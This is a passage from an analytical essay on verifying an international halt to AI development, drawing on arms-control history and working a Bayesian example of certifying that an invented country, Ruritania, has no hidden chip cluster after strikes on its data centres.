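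Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. In a post for MIRI, Scher discusses finding out through a closely supervised "shadow" project that would try to match what a hidden team could achieve with the same number of chips. Scher is undecided about the idea because the supervisors might build what they were trying to prevent.

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist, doubts that experts can settle how much verification is adequate. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), she argues that governments agree on verification when the important players want a treaty and think its checks will not be too burdensome. Players who don't want a treaty exploit the real difficulties of designing those checks. Summarizing Gallagher's later work in *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that technical evidence about the detection limits of instruments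 and the drawbacks of evasion narrows the range of reasonable positions, and politicians then choose within that range. Allan Krass similarly concluded in a 1985 book for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, that negotiators have to decide how much verification is enough for each agreement separately.

A dispute in 1987 supports Gallagher. A later treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and six American agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken it. Under the later formulas that Richards and Zavales give, someone who assumed Nevada's geology would have estimated a legal 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site at about 470 kilotons. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, says American officials corrected for the difference, but by much too little. Reagan sided with the agencies that alleged a violation. His successor withdrew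 the charge in 1990, after American scientists took measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister believes politics shaped the accusation, because it relieved pressure on the United States to join a complete test ban.

### When inspection exposes the state that allows it

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put more weight on the danger of being inspected. Inspectors who enter a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it, so the access that reassures their government may make the inspected country less safe.

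Their model sets a minimum and a maximum for openness. The minimum is the level at which cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it, *S* is the most that the agreement can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 0.5. Deterring a project with a 10% chance of success in each period requires at least a 17% chance of detection. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 44%. Monitoring therefore has to be much better for technologies that a state can develop quickly, which may include AI.

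The maximum is the level of openness at which the inspecting state has learned so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. But if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely let inspectors go everywhere.

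Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were. In the INF talks, the United States withdrew its own proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" after realising that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. The two sides instead agreed on narrower inspections and a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

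Coe and Vaynman also think this explains much of Iraq's obstruction. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against him. Their explanation is compatible with Pauly's view that Iraq expected no relief from sanctions, since a government has even less reason to take such a risk if it expects nothing in return.

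The claim that domestic opposition to arms control is a problem only because inspections expose so much goes too far. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. Less revealing inspections would not have changed that policy.

The trade-off would be mild for some parts of an AI halt and severe for others. Inspectors who seal a switched-off data centre learn how many chips it has and where they are, but little about what the chips were for. To find hidden chips, they might have to search military bases and intelligence agencies, which would expose far more.

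### Daley's feedback loop and Scher's answer

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

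AI speeds up the loop. Even a summary of how busy a laboratory's chips are might reveal how often it runs experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Improved monitoring can therefore make a state less willing to be monitored. More efficient training also gives opponents a legitimate reason to call the agreed limit outdated.

Daley thinks governments could slow the loop but not stop it. They could design monitoring equipment that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets, and let the inspected state check what the equipment recorded. A panel that both sides trusted could test proposed ways of cheating, so that opponents could not treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. Scientists could also start joint trials before governments commit themselves to positions. An international group ran such trials for the nuclear test ban, but the work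 took two decades.

Scher's post for MIRI, which answers the objection that countries would cheat, is more hopeful. Scher expects that leaders who shared even a fraction of MIRI's fear of extinction would accept fairly invasive checks, pay billions of dollars to improve them, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused them. Scher calls this "verification at gunpoint".

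Daley and Scher make different assumptions about how governments see AI. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China keep developing AI but warn each other of large training runs. That agreement depends on both governments valuing the warning and neither expecting a small lead to become permanent. Scher assumes that leaders have come to see superintelligence as a threat to everyone, including whoever builds it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the gain from cheating, *G*, would then be negative. A government that believed this would have no wish to cheat and would probably put up with a lot of spying.

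Scher's answer is convincing for governments that already fear superintelligence, but a government targeted by protective action is more likely to want it. Such a government would admit inspectors to avoid being bombed, and might obstruct them again once the threat had passed, as Iraq did in 1998.

Fear also raises the standard of proof, because a leader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will tolerate less doubt, even while accepting more intrusion. Scher expects some chips to escape the inspectors and hopes they will be too few to matter. A frightened government might well disagree and refuse to certify that anyone has stopped. Shared fear would therefore weaken the worry about espionage in Daley's loop but strengthen the demand for ever more proof.

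### Who should judge

The test ban negotiators also disagreed about who would decide when to inspect. The West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, and the Soviet Union wanted a commission in which each member had a veto. In 1962 eight neutral states proposed that an international scientific commission, with seven of its fifteen members from non-aligned countries, choose which events to investigate. The West rejected the proposal.

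An agency's experts can estimate how likely they were to find a hidden site of a given size. Governments have to decide how high that likelihood must be, and they would do best to write that standard into the agreement before anyone uses force. If they wait, the state taking action can keep raising the standard, as Iraq found when the conditions for lifting the sanctions against it changed.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an international body's inspectors 47% of the time, either from a new agency or an existing one. These figures show what governments chose, which is not necessarily what worked best.

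| Who inspects | Example | Main advantage | Main difficulty after a strike on an AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory under the INF Treaty | A strong motive to find violations | The attacker may be one of the inspectors |
| A new agency | The OPCW for chemical weapons | Findings that are harder to dismiss as partisan | It could take years to set up |
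| An existing agency | The IAEA in Iran | Trained inspectors and working procedures | Its staff would have to learn about AI |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new agency for AI, with continuous remote monitoring and on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state that has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would help at a known data centre, but a hidden one would send the agency no data.

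Staffing would be difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while leading AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 200 specialists $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, which is less than the price of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example. Even well-paid inspectors might hesitate to offend an AI company they hoped to work for later. The OPCW makes its staff leave after seven years, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn against copying this rule because it drives away expertise. Governments could lend specialists to a new agency more quickly than it could hire its own, but some of them might be spies.

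The agency would also depend on intelligence from states with an interest in its conclusion. A government that wanted to continue its strikes could pass on every suspicious satellite image and hold back the reassuring ones. The agency could buy commercial images to check what it was told, and insist on knowing whether reports from different governments came from the same informant.

Information that leaves the agency is just as sensitive. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep spies out. The draft agreement instead gives the United States and China everything its agency receives. Keeping the raw evidence inside the agency would make a target state more willing to cooperate, but the two countries would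 have to trust conclusions they could not check for themselves.

The head of the agency would come under pressure from governments that wanted a particular answer. During the test ban talks, the Soviet Union objected to a single administrator and proposed a board of three, which it thought would be fairer to all sides. Such a board could easily deadlock, but a single head is easier to remove. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, after an American campaign against him. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

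Under the draft agreement, neither the United States nor China could recall the Director-General on its own, but a Director-General who displeased both would have no protection. The draft could instead give the Director-General a single long term and allow dismissal only for misconduct. If the agency also had to publish its findings as soon as it reached them, governments would have less time to press for changes.

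## A worked example: certifying one country after a strike on its data centres

Ruritania is an invented country that has joined the draft agreement. Another member has bombed its main AI site, a data centre with 10,000 H100s, and the Ruritanian government says it has stopped all banned work. Sales records show that the country bought 14,000 H100s. The government says it resold the other 4,000, but the buyers have gone out of business. If those chips are in a hidden cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The agency must decide whether it is sure enough that no such cluster exists.

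Every number about Ruritania is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a hidden cluster exists, before any search | 20% |
| Chance that a full search would find the cluster if it exists | 80% |
| Chance that inspectors "find" a cluster that does not exist | 0%, because they go inside and look |
| Buildings that could house the cluster | 200 |
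| Harm from a false clearance compared with a false refusal | 99 times as great |

### After a search that finds nothing

Of 1,000 countries in Ruritania's position, 200 would have a hidden cluster. The search would find 160 of these clusters and miss 40. It would also find nothing in the 800 countries without one. Inspectors would therefore find nothing in 840 countries, and 40 of those, or 4.8%, would have a hidden cluster.

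Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. If *p* is the chance of a hidden cluster before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, then

chance after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 20% and *d* at 80%, this is 0.04/0.84, or 4.8%. To bring the chance down to 1%, the agency would have to raise *d* to about 96%, cutting its risk of missing a cluster from one in five to about one in 25.

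Nobody knows whether a real search could do that. Koopmanschap and Barten give no overall probability of finding a site a government is trying to hide. They say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve.

The answer also depends on the starting figure, and governments would certainly disagree about what it should be for Ruritania. Courts face the same difficulty when they try to express guilt as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes several ways of choosing a starting figure but finds none that is clearly correct.

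| Starting chance of a hidden cluster | After an 80% search finds nothing | Detection needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a friendly government) | 1.0% | 81% |
| 20% (the agency) | 4.8% | 96% |
| 50% (the acting state) | 17% | 99% |

The agency could make this disagreement easier to discuss by splitting it into parts. After Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, search teams failed to find the wreck for almost two years. Stone, Keller and colleagues combined three estimates of where the aircraft had hit the water, weighted at 35%, 35% and 30%, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They then used Bayes' rule to lower the probability of each area that earlier teams had searched. The next expedition found the wreck within a week. For Ruritania, the agency could likewise publish the weight it gives to each explanation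 for the 4,000 chips, such as resale, smuggling abroad and a secret project. Governments could then argue about particular weights instead of the total.

### Three methods and one bunker

Several mediocre methods can together have a 96% chance of finding a hidden cluster, as long as they fail for different reasons. Suppose the agency uses satellite images, electricity records and interviews, and each has a 66% chance of finding the cluster. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34, or 3.9%. If all three find nothing, the remaining chance of a hidden cluster is just under 1%.

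Real methods are seldom independent. If the government put the chips in an existing army bunker with its own generators, and staffed it with loyal officers, satellites would show nothing new, the electricity company would have no record of the load, and nobody would talk. Suppose a concealment effort like this defeats all three methods in 10% of cases. The chance of missing the cluster is then 10% plus 3.9% of the other 90%, or 13.5%, which leaves a 3.3% chance that it exists.

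Adding more methods with the same weakness would hardly help. Even if they found every cluster outside a bunker, the remaining chance would be 2.4%. To reach 1% with the original three methods, the agency would have to believe that such a concealment effort would succeed in only about one case in 1,000.

The search for Flight 447 went wrong in a similar way. Each of the aircraft's two recorders had a beacon that should have emitted sound underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing, although they appear to have covered the area where the wreck lay. The crash had apparently damaged the beacons. Having a second beacon added little protection because the same accident could disable both.

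The statistician A. H. Welsh noted in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the later team would never have found the wreck if it had treated that area as cleared. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) recommends calculating the joint probability of beacon failure and each possible location of the wreck. The agency could do the same with the bunker. Each time the three methods found nothing, the bunker would become more likely relative to other hiding places, and the agency would have more reason to try a method that a bunker could not defeat, such as tracing the supposed resales.

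### Sampling the chips that survived

Suppose 7,000 chips at the bombed site still work and the strike wrecked 3,000. Inspectors have sealed the 7,000 in crates and want to know whether Ruritania has replaced any with dummies. Nuclear inspectors have a standard way of deciding how many items to test. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

where *N* is the number of items, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and *D* is the number of items a state would have to falsify to obtain a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb. Inspectors round *n* up to a whole number.

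*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity for this low-enriched fuel is 75 kg, so a state would have to take 15 assemblies to get that much. Inspectors need to test only five assemblies to have a 50% chance of catching it.

The IAEA sets higher detection goals where the danger is greater. Geist lists 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for less sensitive material, and 20% for checking the seals on the less sensitive material. For the Ruritanian chips, meeting a 90% goal would take 17 tests if 1,000 chips had been replaced, but 939 tests if only 16 had been. The draft agreement does not define a "significant quantity" of chips for this purpose.

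The IAEA's glossary also lists ways of cheating such a test. For example, a state can borrow material from another facility during an inspection and return it afterwards. Ruritania could borrow chips from a university, so inspectors should count the chips at all declared sites on the same day.

The IAEA applies its 90% goal to declared material, mostly in countries that nobody suspects. If the chance of cheating is 1% to begin with, and a check that would detect it 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. In Ruritania, which needs a 96% detection rate, the same check would leave a 2.4% chance of cheating.

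### Twenty inspections a year

The draft agreement would normally limit the agency to 20 challenge inspections a year in Ruritania. If there is a hidden cluster, and it is equally likely to be in any of 200 buildings, a year's inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it. A year without a discovery would therefore lower the chance that the cluster exists by only 1.6 percentage points, from 20% to 18.4%.

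With a single building to find, *D* in the IAEA's formula is 1, so the number of inspections is 200 times the desired detection probability.

| Detection goal | Buildings to inspect | Time at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 2 years |
| 50% | 100 | 5 years |
| 90% | 180 | 9 years |
| 96% | 192 | Almost 10 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. The IAEA calculates detection probability by combining the chance of choosing the right item with the chance of recognising that something is wrong with it. If inspectors recognised a disguised data centre only 80% of the time, a year's visits would have an 8% chance of finding it. Ruritania could also move the cluster to a randomly chosen building every year. Ten years of inspections would then have a 65% chance of finding it, even if inspectors always recognised it.

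Good leads improve the odds far more than a few extra visits. Stone and colleagues describe the general principle, which is to divide the available hours among areas to maximise the total chance of success. Suppose electricity records and informants point to 20 of the 200 buildings, and there is an 80% chance that the cluster, if it exists, is in one of them. Inspectors could visit all 20 in the first year, and finding nothing would reduce the chance that the cluster exists to 4.8%.

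Inspections would achieve less in the second year, because the inspectors would have used up their leads. Twenty visits among the other 180 buildings would lower the chance only to 4.3%, and reaching 1% would take more than seven years after the first, so the agency would do better to spend its money on new leads.

Bad leads would make the agency overconfident. If the 20 buildings had only a 30% chance of including the cluster, the correct figure after the first year would be 15%, but the agency would report 4.8%. Many of the leads would come from foreign intelligence services, and Ruritania might plant some. The agency could test the leads on a smaller scale by checking whether they pointed to the data centres it already knew about.

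### Setting the standard from the costs of error

The calculations so far show how much doubt remains. To decide how much is acceptable, the agency has to compare the harm from each kind of mistake.

Legal theorists have used this approach for criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court that wants to minimise expected harm should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90%. For a certificate, let *q* be the chance that a hidden cluster exists and *R* the harm from a false clearance divided by the harm from a false refusal. The expected harm from certifying is then *qR*, and the expected harm from refusing is 1 − *q*. Certifying is better if

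*q* < 1 / (1 + *R*)

| False clearance compared with false refusal (*R*) | Greatest acceptable chance of a hidden cluster | Detection needed, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 56% |
| 20 times as bad | 4.8% | 80% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 96% |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1% | 99.6% |

The single search that was 80% effective would therefore be just enough to clear the country if the government thought a false clearance was 20 times as bad as a false refusal. If the government thought it was 99 times as bad, the agency would have to keep searching.

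With a threshold alone, a country that started with a 0.5% chance of having a hidden cluster would qualify for a certificate without any inspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem, in which 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and a court has no evidence about which one did not take part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people would not convict any of them on that basis. One response is to require evidence that is reasonably complete as well as persuasive. The agreement could do this by listing checks that the agency must carry out whatever the starting probability.

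The agency also has to certify several claims. Suppose it is 99% sure that there is no hidden cluster, 99% sure that the known chips are off, and 99% sure that banned research has stopped. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 97%. The agreement would have to specify whether the 1% limit applied to each claim or to the whole certificate.

### If a false clearance could mean extinction

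The drafters would probably reject a ratio of 99 to 1 as far too low. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If a false clearance would kill all eight billion people alive, and a false refusal would kill 1,000 Ruritanians, the ratio is eight million to one. The search's chance of missing the cluster could then be at most about one in two million. Anyone who also counted the loss of all future generations might treat the harm as infinite. No evidence would then be enough, because the chance of a hidden cluster can never be zero.

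That argument would also justify bombing countries that nobody suspects, because the chance is not exactly zero in any country. It also assumes that every hidden cluster leads to extinction. A run of 10^24 FLOP is about 500 times smaller than the one that produced Grok 4, which did not cause extinction. If a cluster like Ruritania's had one chance in a million of causing extinction, the ratio would fall to eight to one, and the 4.8% left after a single search would be acceptable. If it had one chance in 100, the ratio would be 80,000 to one. People who disagree about certification may be disagreeing about the probability that such a cluster causes extinction, which inspectors cannot measure.

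Monitoring can also continue after the strikes end. The agency should compare the danger if strikes stop and inspectors stay with the danger if strikes continue. Suppose inspectors who can move freely would catch a hidden cluster in time in 90% of cases, while continued strikes, with inspectors shut out, would stop it in 60%. With a 4.8% chance that the cluster exists, the chance that it exists and is not caught or stopped is about 0.5% if the strikes end and 1.9% if they continue. Extinction would be equally bad in both cases, so giving it more weight strengthens the case for stopping the strikes.

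This reply depends on monitoring being at least as effective as force. Monitoring probably would be against a hidden cluster, since pilots cannot bomb a building that nobody has found. But if strikes had cut off the whole country's electricity, they might stop 95% of hidden projects, and someone who feared extinction would have a reason to continue them, even though Ruritanians would suffer terribly. Monitoring would also have to be fast. The IAEA plans inspections partly around how long a state would need to make bomb components, which is seven to ten days if it already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal. Ruritania's 4,000 chips could exceed the draft's training limit in about the same time.

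### Ending the action in stages

With a single certificate, the agency has to wait until it is sure enough to end all protective action at once. At a limit of 1%, the strikes on Ruritania would continue after the first search, and inspectors might be unable to carry out another under bombardment. The agreement could instead set a separate standard for each step in ending the action and make the early steps easy to reverse.

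Suppose a mistaken pause in strikes would be three times as bad as a mistaken refusal to pause, because the strikes could resume within days. The acceptable chance of a hidden cluster is then 25%. Ruritania's is 20%, so it qualifies for a pause immediately. During the pause it admits inspectors and seals or surrenders its surviving chips. Once the first search has found nothing, the agency issues a provisional certificate. If wrongly issuing this certificate would be 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the limit is 5%, and Ruritania's chance after the search is just below that, at 4.8%.

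The final certificate keeps the ratio of 99 to 1. A second, independent search, also 80% effective, would reduce the chance of a hidden cluster to 0.99%. If the agency could not arrange one, continued monitoring might lower the chance enough, but more slowly. If monitoring had a 10% chance each month of exposing an existing cluster, 16 months without a discovery would be enough.

Staging has its own risks. Ruritania could use the pause to move its 4,000 chips, which would fit in eight lorries. It might also remain on a provisional certificate for years, as Iraq would have under the 120-day sanctions suspensions it was offered in 1999. The agreement could prevent such a delay by making the provisional certificate final after a fixed period unless the agency reported a violation.

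Under the present draft, somebody could block almost every step.

| Step | Who could block it | Possible change to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in strikes | The acting state | Require a pause once Ruritania agrees to admit inspectors |
| Access | Ruritania, by refusing entry, or the United States or China, by vetoing an inspection | Approve all inspections during the pause in advance |
| Sealing or surrender of chips | Ruritania, or the United States or China, by vetoing the agency's approval | Approve a standard procedure in advance |
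| Provisional certificate | The United States or China | Let the Director-General issue it for 30 days |
| Review and final certificate | The United States or China | Let the agency's finding stand unless both reject it |
| Resumption of strikes | Nobody, if a member claims credible evidence | Require a finding by the agency first |

The 30-day certificate resembles a power in the draft that lets the Director-General make urgent changes to the training limits for thirty days before the Council must approve them. A similar power to certify would protect Ruritania for a month without either great power having voted for it.

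Surrendering chips also needs a new rule. Article V counts broken chips as working until the agency has arranged certification of their destruction, so the 3,000 wrecked chips would still count towards Ruritania's total. Negotiators could let the agency stop counting them if camera footage or other records from before the strike showed they were in the building.

The rule for resuming strikes would be the hardest to agree on. If the acting state could resume whenever it liked, Ruritania would gain little by cooperating. If resumption needed the consent of both the United States and China, an ally of Ruritania could shield a real violation. Requiring a finding by the agency is a reasonable compromise, provided neither the United States nor China can veto it. The agreement could list what would count as a violation, such as an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s or a refusal to admit inspectors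 within 24 hours.

A sensor alarm alone should not be grounds for resuming strikes. The IAEA generally sets its statistical tests to give a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the agency ran one such test on Ruritania's sealed chips every week, an honest government would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Inspectors should visit the site after an alarm, and strikes should resume only if they find a violation or Ruritania keeps them out.
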